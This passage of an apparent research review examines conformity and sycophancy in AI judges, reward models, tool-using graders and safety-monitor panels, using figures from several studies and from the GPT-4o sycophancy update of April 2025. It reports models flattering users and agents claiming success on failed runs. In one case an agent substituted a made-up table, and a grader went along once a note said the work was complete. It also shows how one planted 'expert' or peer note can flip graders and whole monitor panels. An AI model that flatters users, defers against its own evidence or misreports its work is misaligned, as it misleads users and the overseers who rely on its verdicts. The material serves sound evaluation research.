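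This is the best evidence so far that apparent conformity in current models is mostly an overreaction to information. However, in both versions, the model was told that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed a tendency to please that would appear in an ordinary conversation. The model also gave somewhat more weight to an unsupported claim when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

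### Did the answer change, or the judge?

When several models discuss a question before a judge rates the result, social cues can affect the rating both by changing the answer and by changing how the judge reacts to it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*.

Four open models answered questions in a few sentences and then answered again after seeing other responses. Guerra and colleagues added features to those responses one at a time to find out which mattered. They showed a candidate answer once as plain text, repeated it six times, attributed it to six named people, and then gave one of those people a title such as "team leader". Judges rated the revised answers from 1 to 5 without seeing what the models had been shown.

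| Added feature | Change in average rating, three data sets |
|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Attribution to named people | −0.15 to −0.07 |
| Authority title for one of them | −0.04 to −0.03 |

Attributing the answer to a person did the most damage in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, but in Hu and Qu's, named people were no more persuasive than bare text. The wording may explain the conflict. Guerra and colleagues introduced the plain text as "some other candidate answer text", without claiming the answer was right, while the named people said they thought it was. Attribution therefore added an assertion as well as a speaker. A line such as "The answer is B" would have been a stricter control because it makes the assertion without naming a speaker.

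Authority also has a large effect that doesn't show in the averages. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic classifier estimated the probability that each answer endorsed the false claim. The average was 25.5% when six peers without titles were wrong, and 39.7% when one of the six had a title. When the peers were right or divided, the title made almost no difference.

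All these figures concern the models that wrote the answers. To measure the judges' own reactions, Guerra and colleagues had them rate the same answer with and without the peer responses. On the misconception questions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when shown correct peer responses and lower ratings when shown wrong ones. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen's ratings barely changed.

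Neither a rise nor a fall in a judge's average rating proves that it conforms, because the analysis did not record whether the rated answer agreed with the peers. If six peers are wrong and the judge sides with them, it will lower its rating of an answer that disagrees with them and raise its rating of one that agrees, so its average rating could move either way.

Guerra and colleagues then checked whether the ratings measured correctness by having the judges rate answers that the benchmark listed as correct or wrong. When the prompt didn't include the correct answer, the judges gave only 73.3% of the correct answers a 4 or 5, and the average ratings were 3.91 for correct answers and 2.32 for wrong ones. When the prompt included it, the share rose to 97.5% and the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

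The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer was apparently the same text as the reference, so the judge only had to match the two. The figures without a reference are the relevant ones, because the judges rated the revised answers that way. A drop of 0.15 points is about a tenth of the gap between a correct and a wrong answer on that scale. But a judge that often fails to give a correct answer a high mark can measure only roughly how much the peers changed.

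### Cues that are right as well as wrong

If an experiment uses only wrong cues, a judge that never changes its verdict gets a perfect score because it has no harmful flips, although it would also ignore every good correction. Adding correct cues exposes this problem. A judge that weighs a cue against its own evidence should give up wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, because it will usually have weaker grounds for the wrong ones, while a judge that merely complies will give up both equally often.

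Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, turned this into a ratio:

selectivity = share of wrong answers corrected by a helpful cue ÷ share of correct answers spoiled by a misleading cue

The cues claimed that experts or a majority supported an answer. For each model, the ratio is the share of wrong answers it corrected divided by the share of correct answers it spoiled. Across nine models, this ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. GPT-4o was highly selective on the factual questions, correcting 20.9% of its wrong answers and spoiling 6.4% of its correct ones. But three of the nine models had factual ratios below 1, and dividing the average correction rate (40.2%) by the average spoiling rate (31.8%) gives only 1.26.

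Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral cues regardless of the cues' direction, but their data can't really show this. Each moral question had two options, and before any cue the models chose the one the benchmark called right 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If the first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the "correct" and "wrong" groups are random halves of the questions, and a cue will change about the same share of answers in each. The ratio of those shares should then be near 1, however carefully the model weighs cues.

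*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports that six wrong peers raised the rate of harmful flips by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six correct peers raised the rate of helpful flips by 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which makes the model harder to correct.

Their baseline also contributes to the difference. It was a divided group in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer therefore already had the most votes, which raises helpful flips and holds down harmful ones before the comparison begins. Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions with neutral filler as a baseline, and their results point the other way:

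harmful flips, source-free: 66.5 − 19.7 = 46.8 points

helpful flips, source-free: 63.1 − 9.6 = 53.5 points

Helpful flips also rose more than harmful ones with labelled persons, named peers and the expert panel. The two experiments used partly different models, but whether models appear easier to mislead than to correct clearly depends on the baseline.

Remedies for social pressure also need to be tested with both wrong and correct suggestions. When Qu and colleagues asked models to look at their answer once more before finalising it, harmful flips with six wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but helpful flips with six correct peers also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but Opus also followed a source described as reliable only 27% of the time,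 compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus's low rates don't by themselves show good judgment.

Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a grader, that an expert had already reviewed a run and disagreed with the verdict the model would otherwise give. The model abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut these rates to 5% and 12%, so the model kept more of its correct verdicts but also more of its wrong ones.

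Whether that is an improvement depends on the reviewer. Suppose the grader is right on 80 of 100 runs, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewer will then contradict 8 of the 80 correct verdicts and 18 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Correct verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts fixed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8 × 0.18 = 1.4 | 18 × 0.30 = 5.4 | +4.0 |
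| Instruction not to defer | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 18 × 0.12 = 2.2 | +1.8 |

With this reviewer, the instruction reduces the number of correct verdicts by about two per 100. If the reviewer were right only half the time, he would contradict 40 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones. The net change in correct verdicts would then be −4.2 without the instruction and −0.8 with it, so the instruction would save more than three.

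### When following others is rational

Suppose an AI judge is 70% sure that an answer deserves a pass. An independent reviewer, who is right 80% of the time on good and bad answers alike, says "fail". Of 100 such answers, 70 deserve a pass and 30 a fail. The reviewer will wrongly fail 14 of the 70 and rightly fail 24 of the 30. Among the 38 answers that he fails, 14 deserve a pass:

probability of "pass" = 14 ÷ (14 + 24) ≈ 37%

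This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The same calculation in odds is easier to extend to several reviewers. The judge starts with odds of 70 to 30 in favour of "pass". The reviewer says "fail" about 20% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, so his verdict multiplies the odds by 20/80, or a quarter:

70/30 × 1/4 ≈ 0.58, and 0.58 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 37%

The judge should therefore change its verdict to "fail", and a test that counted this change as bias would penalise correct reasoning. The change will be a harmful flip in 14 of the 38 cases, so even a perfectly rational judge makes some harmful flips. If the judge had been 95% sure at the start, the same review would have left it 83% sure, and it should have kept its verdict.

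The prompt seldom says how often the reviewer is right, so models have to judge that from a label such as "expert", and they give the label a lot of weight. When nine experts gave the same wrong answer to a reading question in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, models gave that answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the nine were other AI models. Without any cue, models got about 11% of these questions wrong. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine AI models. The expert label also made models more likely to follow correct answers, as we would expect if they treat it as a sign of accuracy.

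*BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring how far models defer to users, uses the Bayesian answer as its standard. Social pressure in the same direction as the evidence increases the error of a model that already overreacts to evidence, but it can accidentally move a model that underreacts closer to the right probability. A judge that becomes more accurate after a cue therefore may not have weighed the cue well.

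### Six copies of one opinion

Suppose the probability of "pass" is 70% before six reviewers, each with 80% accuracy, all say "fail". If the reviewers are independent, each verdict divides the odds of "pass" by four, and the probability drops to about 0.06%. If one reviewer wrote the opinion and the other five copied it without looking at the answer, the copies add no evidence, and the probability should drop only to 37%.

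Most real cases lie between these extremes, because reviewers who work separately may still make the same mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how many independent opinions *k* related ones are worth:

effective number = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for copies. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the same formula to votes by AI models. For the six reviewers it gives:

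| Correlation of errors | Six opinions count as | Probability of "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% |

The formula is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors but only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts. In Shao and colleagues' yes-or-no example, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.7 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.9.

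Shao and colleagues also tested whether AI models discount related reports correctly. The prompts stated how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weights, while Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three exact copies as about 2.9 independent reports. Telling the models to count each source only once brought Haiku closer to the right answer when the reports were copies. The same instruction made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because they ignored useful evidence.

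A judge usually lacks the information in those prompts. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports themselves can give the right probability for both copied and independent reports, so the judge has to know where the reports came from.

Some judges ignore that information. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), AI judges decided whether to believe false claims about invented people. Two smaller models accepted many more claims after three news reports than after one, and a note that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note. Without it, Gemini accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones, although rewording a report does not make it independent.

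However, repeating a claim doesn't always make it more persuasive. In one of Hu and Qu's smaller tests, a line with no source spoiled 91.6% of correct answers when it appeared once, but 74.7% when it appeared six times. With named speakers, the figure rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six. The drop for unsourced lines doesn't fit Hu and Qu's description of repetition as imitating a majority. They suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering.

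Agreement between AI reviewers needs particular caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agents can share documents or tools. Six approvals from closely related models may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A researcher can test whether a judge accounts for this by borrowing a design from *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which keeps two messages the same and changes only whether they rest on one record or two independent ones.

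### What a roar tells a referee

The noise of home fans can contain information about a foul even though the fans are far from independent witnesses. They support the same team, many shout because their neighbours do, and they shout at some clean tackles too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a referee is 40% sure that a visiting player committed a foul, and that the crowd roars at 90% of real fouls and 60% of clean tackles. Of 100 such tackles, the 40 fouls produce 36 roars, and so do the 60 clean tackles. A roar should therefore raise his estimate from 40% to only 50%. Silence is stronger evidence. It follows 4 of the fouls and 24 of the clean tackles, so it should lower his estimate to 14%.

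A referee who reasoned like this would make better decisions with the crowd than without it. His estimates of the chance of a foul would still average 40%, but the number of fouls he called could change. If he blows the whistle whenever a foul is at least as likely as not, he penalises none of these tackles in an empty stadium and 72 of 100 in a full one. A change in the number of fouls or cards therefore can't by itself show that he gave in to pressure. To test for that, an experimenter would need to play the roar after both fouls and clean tackles, using tackles on which experts had agreed the correct decision.

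## Reward models, tool-using graders and monitors

A reward model scores one response at a time, so it gives no verdict between two answers that a cue could flip. Lukassen and colleagues therefore left reward models out of their comparison, since five of the nine CALM tests swap the two answers or refer to them by label.

### Cues in a shared prompt

A user's opinion normally sits in the prompt, which all the responses share. If it raises all their scores equally, training goes on as before, because only the comparison between responses matters. The quantity to measure is therefore the change in the gap between two responses:

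shift = [r(x + c, y₁) − r(x + c, y₂)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, c is the cue, and y₁ is the response that the cue favours. This is the same difference-in-differences as for yellow cards, with two responses in place of two teams. Suppose a user asks whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, and a second version of the prompt adds that he thinks 3.11 is larger. The scores in this example are invented.

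| | No opinion | User's opinion added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (3.11) | −0.4 | 1.5 | +1.9 |
| Right answer (3.8) | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| Gap (wrong minus right) | −2.5 | −0.9 | +1.6 |

The wrong answer gained 1.9 and the other answer gained 0.3, so the shift toward the wrong answer is 1.6.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why the shared part drops out. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a chatbot on a reward model's scores, and sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user.) Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of responses that people have compared, so that

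probability that people prefer y₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Only the difference between the scores appears, so adding the same number to every response to a prompt changes nothing. In the example, the predicted probability that people prefer the wrong answer rises from 8% to 29%. The shared part also drops out of training. In the idealised version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse, the trained chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to

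original probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of the training. A higher score for every response multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. It would not disappear if a developer compared scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only the training examples that score above 2.

Training pushes the chatbot toward whichever answer scores higher, and the shift alone does not determine which one that is. With a gap of −0.9, the right answer still scores higher, so stronger training makes the wrong one rarer. If the opinion had moved the gap to +0.5, a chatbot that originally gave both answers equally often would give the wrong one 62% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 4.

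Replay supplies all four scores, so this comparison doesn't need the football version's parallel-trends assumption. A reward model also doesn't sample words to produce its score, which keeps the repeat baseline close to zero, but the comparison still needs a placebo text.

The calculation is simpler when the cue is part of a response. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less sensitive to superficial features, rewrites the better response without its formatting or tone and measures how much its scoring lead over the worse response changes. The worse response's score cancels out because that response and the prompt stay the same, so the change in the lead is the difference between the two versions' scores. The same would hold for an author's name attached to one response.

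### Reward models and the user's suggestion

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on knowledge and reasoning questions with several possible answers. For each model, they kept the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Dropped the right answer when the user suggested it | Difference |
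|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 39.8% | 23.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 0.4% | 57.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 16.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 10.7% | 20.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 4.1% | 19.6 |

The middle column isn't in the original analysis in this form, but it works as a control. If a reward model drops the right answer after the user has suggested that same answer, deference can't be the reason. DeBERTa probably got many of the questions right by luck, so almost any change to the prompt would have made it get some of them wrong. After the middle column is subtracted, DeBERTa looks about as susceptible as the Skywork models, while AllenAI's model stands out. The subtraction may remove too much, since a reward model that was merely disrupted by the extra text would not always choose the answer the user suggested.

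Fein and colleagues argue that their selection of questions rules out defensible uncertainty, because the reward model had already identified the right answer. The selection does not fully rule it out, because the right answer may have scored only slightly higher than the wrong one. The difference in scores would show this, but it is lost when only the winning answers are counted. They also tried to remove the bias by deleting the part of the model's internal activity most closely associated with agreement. This failed to reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

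For every prompt that contained a user's false belief, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement with the false belief became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

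These figures cover only the first bracket of the formula, the gap with the cue present. If a reward model would have preferred the false claim even without the cue, it is mistaken about the facts and the user didn't sway it. Checking this requires scoring the same responses after a prompt that omits the user's opinion, so the test needs responses that still make sense there, such as "It's 3.11" rather than "You're right, it's 3.11".

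### Where the preference for agreement comes from

The usual explanation is that people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, but people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select the best of many responses, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected responses were more truthful if the prompt shown to the reward model included a request for the truth, so text in a shared prompt can also change the gap for the better. However, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found no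 evidence that prompting steers reward models away from their social biases.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the human comparisons. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so they also classified whether the user's claim was valid, a step missing from the earlier analysis. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

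| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, comes from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involves claims worth agreeing with, except in Chatbot Arena, where people often favored agreement with bad moral claims. Even harmless data could cause problems, because a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right may learn to favor agreement in general.

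Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an LLM judge whose marking scheme stressed values such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with schemes that played down the same values. They had picked these values because they were likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result therefore shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

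*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built its reward from weighted scores on named criteria. It fitted the weights to the preferences of a Gemma model that followed Claude's constitution. Although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Developers can see and change the weights in this kind of reward model, but some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even under strong penalties.

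### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

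Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

An A/B test is normally a randomised experiment, which is a stronger design than any the football researchers had. OpenAI's test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had used much the same measure in training. If people like being agreed with, a more agreeable chatbot will do well on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, whether or not its answers have improved.

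The release is weak evidence about the thumbs signal because OpenAI also changed the use of memory and the freshness of the data in the same update, and the rollback reversed everything at once. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions to the chatbot) late on Sunday, April 27, a day before it started the rollback, so even a day-by-day comparison of ChatGPT's answers would mix the effects of two corrections. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

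A cleaner test would be to train two versions of the model that differ only in the thumbs signal. If the signals can score stored responses, an easier test would be to calculate the shift under the old and new mixes of rewards. A larger shift under the new mix would have been a warning before any user saw the model.

### Graders that find the truth and then defer

A tool-using grader can check the work itself, so other people's opinions should matter less. Brown and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The five data sets covered web research, file management, databases, terminal work and software repairs, and automatic checks determined whether each run had succeeded. As before, the grader received a note from a supposed "domain expert" that contradicted the verdict it gave without the note.

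On every data set, the note led every grader to reverse some of its correct verdicts, up to 40% in the worst case. Even a remark by someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run reversed about one in ten.

The record of the grader's investigation is more informative than its final verdict. In the database migration example, where 0.99 and 0.70 are the grader's confidence in its pass and in its fail, the grader found all 200 rows and then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, and it accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. The other two graders more often made up a reason to agree with the note or stopped looking too early.

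Claude graders sometimes did that too. In one task, an agent had to sort nine files by size. With the note, the grader confirmed that every file was in the right folder. It still failed the run because a checker might look in a different directory, although its own commands had shown that it was in the right one. In another task, the agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note, the grader made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After a note saying that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete.

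A panel of three AI models sorted the flips into these categories, and one of the models, Opus, was also among the graders being tested. The shares are therefore approximate, but cases like the migration are hard to interpret any other way. In these cases the grader openly cited the expert as its reason, whereas *The Judge Who Never Admits* reported influence that the judges did not acknowledge.

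In the migration, deferring to the expert was probably wrong. A grader that is 99% sure of a pass has odds of 99 to 1. If the expert is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, his "fail" divides these odds by 9, which leaves 11 to 1, or about 92% in favour of a pass. The expert would have to be right more than 99% of the time to justify changing the verdict. This calculation takes the grader's stated confidence at face value, and graders can be overconfident, but a count of 200 rows leaves little room for doubt.

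The Claude graders changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). For the other two graders, the correlation was negative. Brown and colleagues infer that more investigation will not fix the problem, but the note itself may have affected the number of steps. A grader whose findings contradict an expert has a reason to keep checking, and those are the runs with a correct verdict to overturn. Researchers would have to randomly vary the number of permitted steps to settle this.

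In a further test with Sonnet, notes that asserted a fault had much more effect than notes that asked the grader to check for one. The effect grew as the wording became more certain, from "might" to "definitely". It was largest when the note came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier LLM judge, but an assertion with no stated source also had a substantial effect. A note in the middle of the agent's record had about half the effect of one in the instructions or at the end.

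On four of the five data sets, the grader reversed more correct verdicts after notes claiming failure than after notes claiming success. Software repairs were the exception, perhaps because the agents' records contained passing tests that the grader could not easily dismiss.

Brown and colleagues also tried remedies besides telling the grader not to defer. Requiring the grader to cite evidence for each requirement reduced harmful flips only from 18% to 16%, while helpful flips fell from 30% to 19%. A second check that reversed any "fail" without a specific observed fault also reduced harmful flips only to 16%, but helpful flips stayed at 29%.

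Replay is harder with tool-using graders than with ordinary ones. The researcher has to restore the database or folder to the same state before each run, and a grader that searches the live web may find different pages the second time.

### The agent's own account

The record a grader reads usually includes the agent's comments on its own work, so the grader sees an interested party's opinion even without a reviewer's note. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 runs in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

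The judges mostly erred by accepting failed runs that the agent had declared successful. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots. On a subset of 284 hard runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. Human annotators had disagreed on most of these runs, so the low figures do not describe the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

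This leniency is compatible with the finding that graders are easier to push towards "fail". Brown and colleagues measured how a note changes a verdict, and the agent's account was present both with and without the note, so its effect cancels out of their comparison. One could measure that effect by deleting the agent's comments, keeping its actions and screenshots, and replaying the run. The effect matters for training because developers also use such judges as reward models, and an agent rewarded for declaring success may learn to declare it more often.

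### Safety panels

Developers sometimes have several monitors vote on whether content is unsafe, so that the majority can correct one model's mistake. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested how such a panel votes when every model first sees the same misleading message. Six open models judged items from six data sets, such as the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" They then judged each item again after reading six lines from fictional peers, who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

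All six models initially called the fish question safe, but switched to unsafe after the peers had called it unsafe. The table gives the false-alarm rates for all harmless items. Its last column shows the rate the panel would have if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated.

| | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel, if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
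| Six peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

Abstaining peers, who gave no opinion, alone raised the average reviewer's rate by 20 points, and the wrong label added another 31. Gemma's average severity rating rose from 0.6 to 7.6 out of 10 when the peers abstained. The exact form of this control seems to matter a great deal. In a separate test that varied the number of wrong peers, Mistral flagged every harmless item it had first called safe, even when no peer was wrong. But with the main experiment's abstaining peers, it flagged only 22% of the harmless items in one of the same data sets. Hu and Qu did not test the wrong label without attributing it to anyone, so the 31 points also combine the effect of the peers with that of the label itself.

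### Why the vote failed

Voting helps when most reviewers are right and they make different mistakes, a principle known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of six reviewers independently raises a false alarm with probability p, the chance that at least four do so is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

| Each reviewer's false-alarm rate | Panel's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.7% |
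| 58% | 50% |
| 87.5% | 97% |

The panel suppresses mistakes that a minority of reviewers make and amplifies those that a large majority make. When the reviewers' average false-alarm rate is 58%, the panel's is only 50% because a tie counts as "safe". A shared message can push most reviewers into the same mistake together. The real panel's rate reached 100%, rather than the 97% expected from similar reviewers, because the reviewers differed. If five of them flag everything and the sixth flags a quarter of the items, the average is 87.5%, but the five win every vote. The larger of the two Qwen models did largely resist, but this didn't change the panel's verdicts.

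Once the message had changed the reviewers' individual rates, the panel's result was what unrelated mistakes would produce. This differs somewhat from the problem of six copied opinions. The message affected the reviewers before they voted, so adding more reviewers who react the same way would not repair the damage. Without a message, the panel did worse than unrelated mistakes would predict, because the reviewers found the same items difficult.

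When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the average reviewer's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the same panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Here the reviewers who gave in were a minority, and the others outvoted them.

### Pushes towards "unsafe"

When peers contradicted the verdict a reviewer had given after the abstentions, the reviewer switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of cases and to "safe" in only 16.8%. The figures for individual reviewers are less uniform.

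| Reviewer | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | no cases | 0% |

Gemma and OLMo already called almost everything unsafe when the peers abstained, so they add thousands of cases where the model did not switch to "safe" and almost none in the other direction. Without them, the pooled rates are about 75% and 30%. The difference is still large, but it comes from Llama and Mistral. Both Qwen models reacted about equally in the two directions.

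Caution is one possible reason. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a monitor should flag anything with more than a 1-in-11 chance of being unsafe. A weak hint can push a harmless item above that threshold, but it takes strong evidence to bring a suspicious one below it. The prompts gave no such weighting, but the models may have learned something similar in safety training. Another possible explanation is that "unsafe" was option A and "safe" was option B, and an unsure model may default to A. Swapping the options would test this.

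The preference also depends on who gives the opinion. When one supposed senior reviewer said that harmful items were safe, four of the six models changed their verdicts, including Gemma, which had never followed the peers when they said the same.

In football and in the CALM tests, close calls were the easiest to sway. Here, by contrast, the wrong peers changed 85.7% of verdicts on harmless items that a reviewer had rated 0 out of 10 for severity, and 65.0% on those it had rated higher. This difference may only reflect which models give zeros. For example, the resistant Qwen model rated the fish question 3, while the others rated it 0. Comparing items within each model would be more informative.

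### Small open models and deployed monitors

The panel consisted of models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their instructions were to solve multiple-choice questions. When judging alone, they flagged more than a third of harmless items, partly because some data sets contain questions that only sound dangerous. Few companies would deploy a monitor with so many false alarms. The 2026 judges in the CALM tests also reacted much less to a claimed majority, although they were comparing answers and saw one sentence about the majority instead of six separate opinions.

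Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models on at most 40 harmless items from each of three data sets. Peers' wrong judgments changed all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's "safe" verdicts, 78 to 95% of GPT-4o mini's, 8 to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 12 to 58% of GPT-5.4 mini's. Newer models were mostly less susceptible, but GPT-5.4 mini, the newest, was more susceptible than GPT-4.1 mini.

Differences this large determine whether voting works. By the formula above, a panel of six independent reviewers who each flip 12% of harmless items would produce almost no false alarms, while a panel of six who each flip 58% would flag half of the harmless items. The 100% result therefore applies only to these six models and this message. To learn its own panel's rate, a company has to replay stored items with the notes and summaries its monitors actually receive, and count false alarms and misses separately.

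A panel could also vote before any reviewer sees the shared message. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the panel's false-alarm rate before the message was 21.6%. Asking a reviewer to think independently afterwards was a poor substitute, restoring only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model with enough cases to test.

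## Visible reputation and leaked identities at the ICLR 2026 conference

Referees judge tackles and AI judges mostly judge text, so the two sets of findings are hard to compare directly. Academic peer review allows a closer comparison, because people and AI models can rate the same papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, makes its reviews public, including those of rejected papers. It keeps authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. But many authors post their papers on arXiv, a public server for research papers, before the reviews begin, so a reviewer can find out who wrote a paper by searching for its title.

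*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these preprints to divide the submissions to ICLR 2026. A paper is open if its preprint appeared before reviewing began on October 10, 2025, and blind if none appeared before the decisions on January 25, 2026. Papers first posted between those dates are in neither group. Of the 13,726 papers that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind. The researchers then had AI models rate 600 of the conference's papers with a note about the author's reputation. This is the closest any study has come to pairing a natural experiment on human judges with a test of AI judges.

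### Ratings and the authors' institutions

Zhao and colleagues placed each author's institution on a ten-tier scale, with the world's top ten universities in the highest tier and those ranked below 1,000 or unranked in the lowest. A language model placed companies on the same scale. The slopes in the table show how much a paper's average rating, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, rises with each step up in tier.

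| Whose reputation | Open slope | Blind slope | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all authors | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Most reputable author | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| First author | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.306 |

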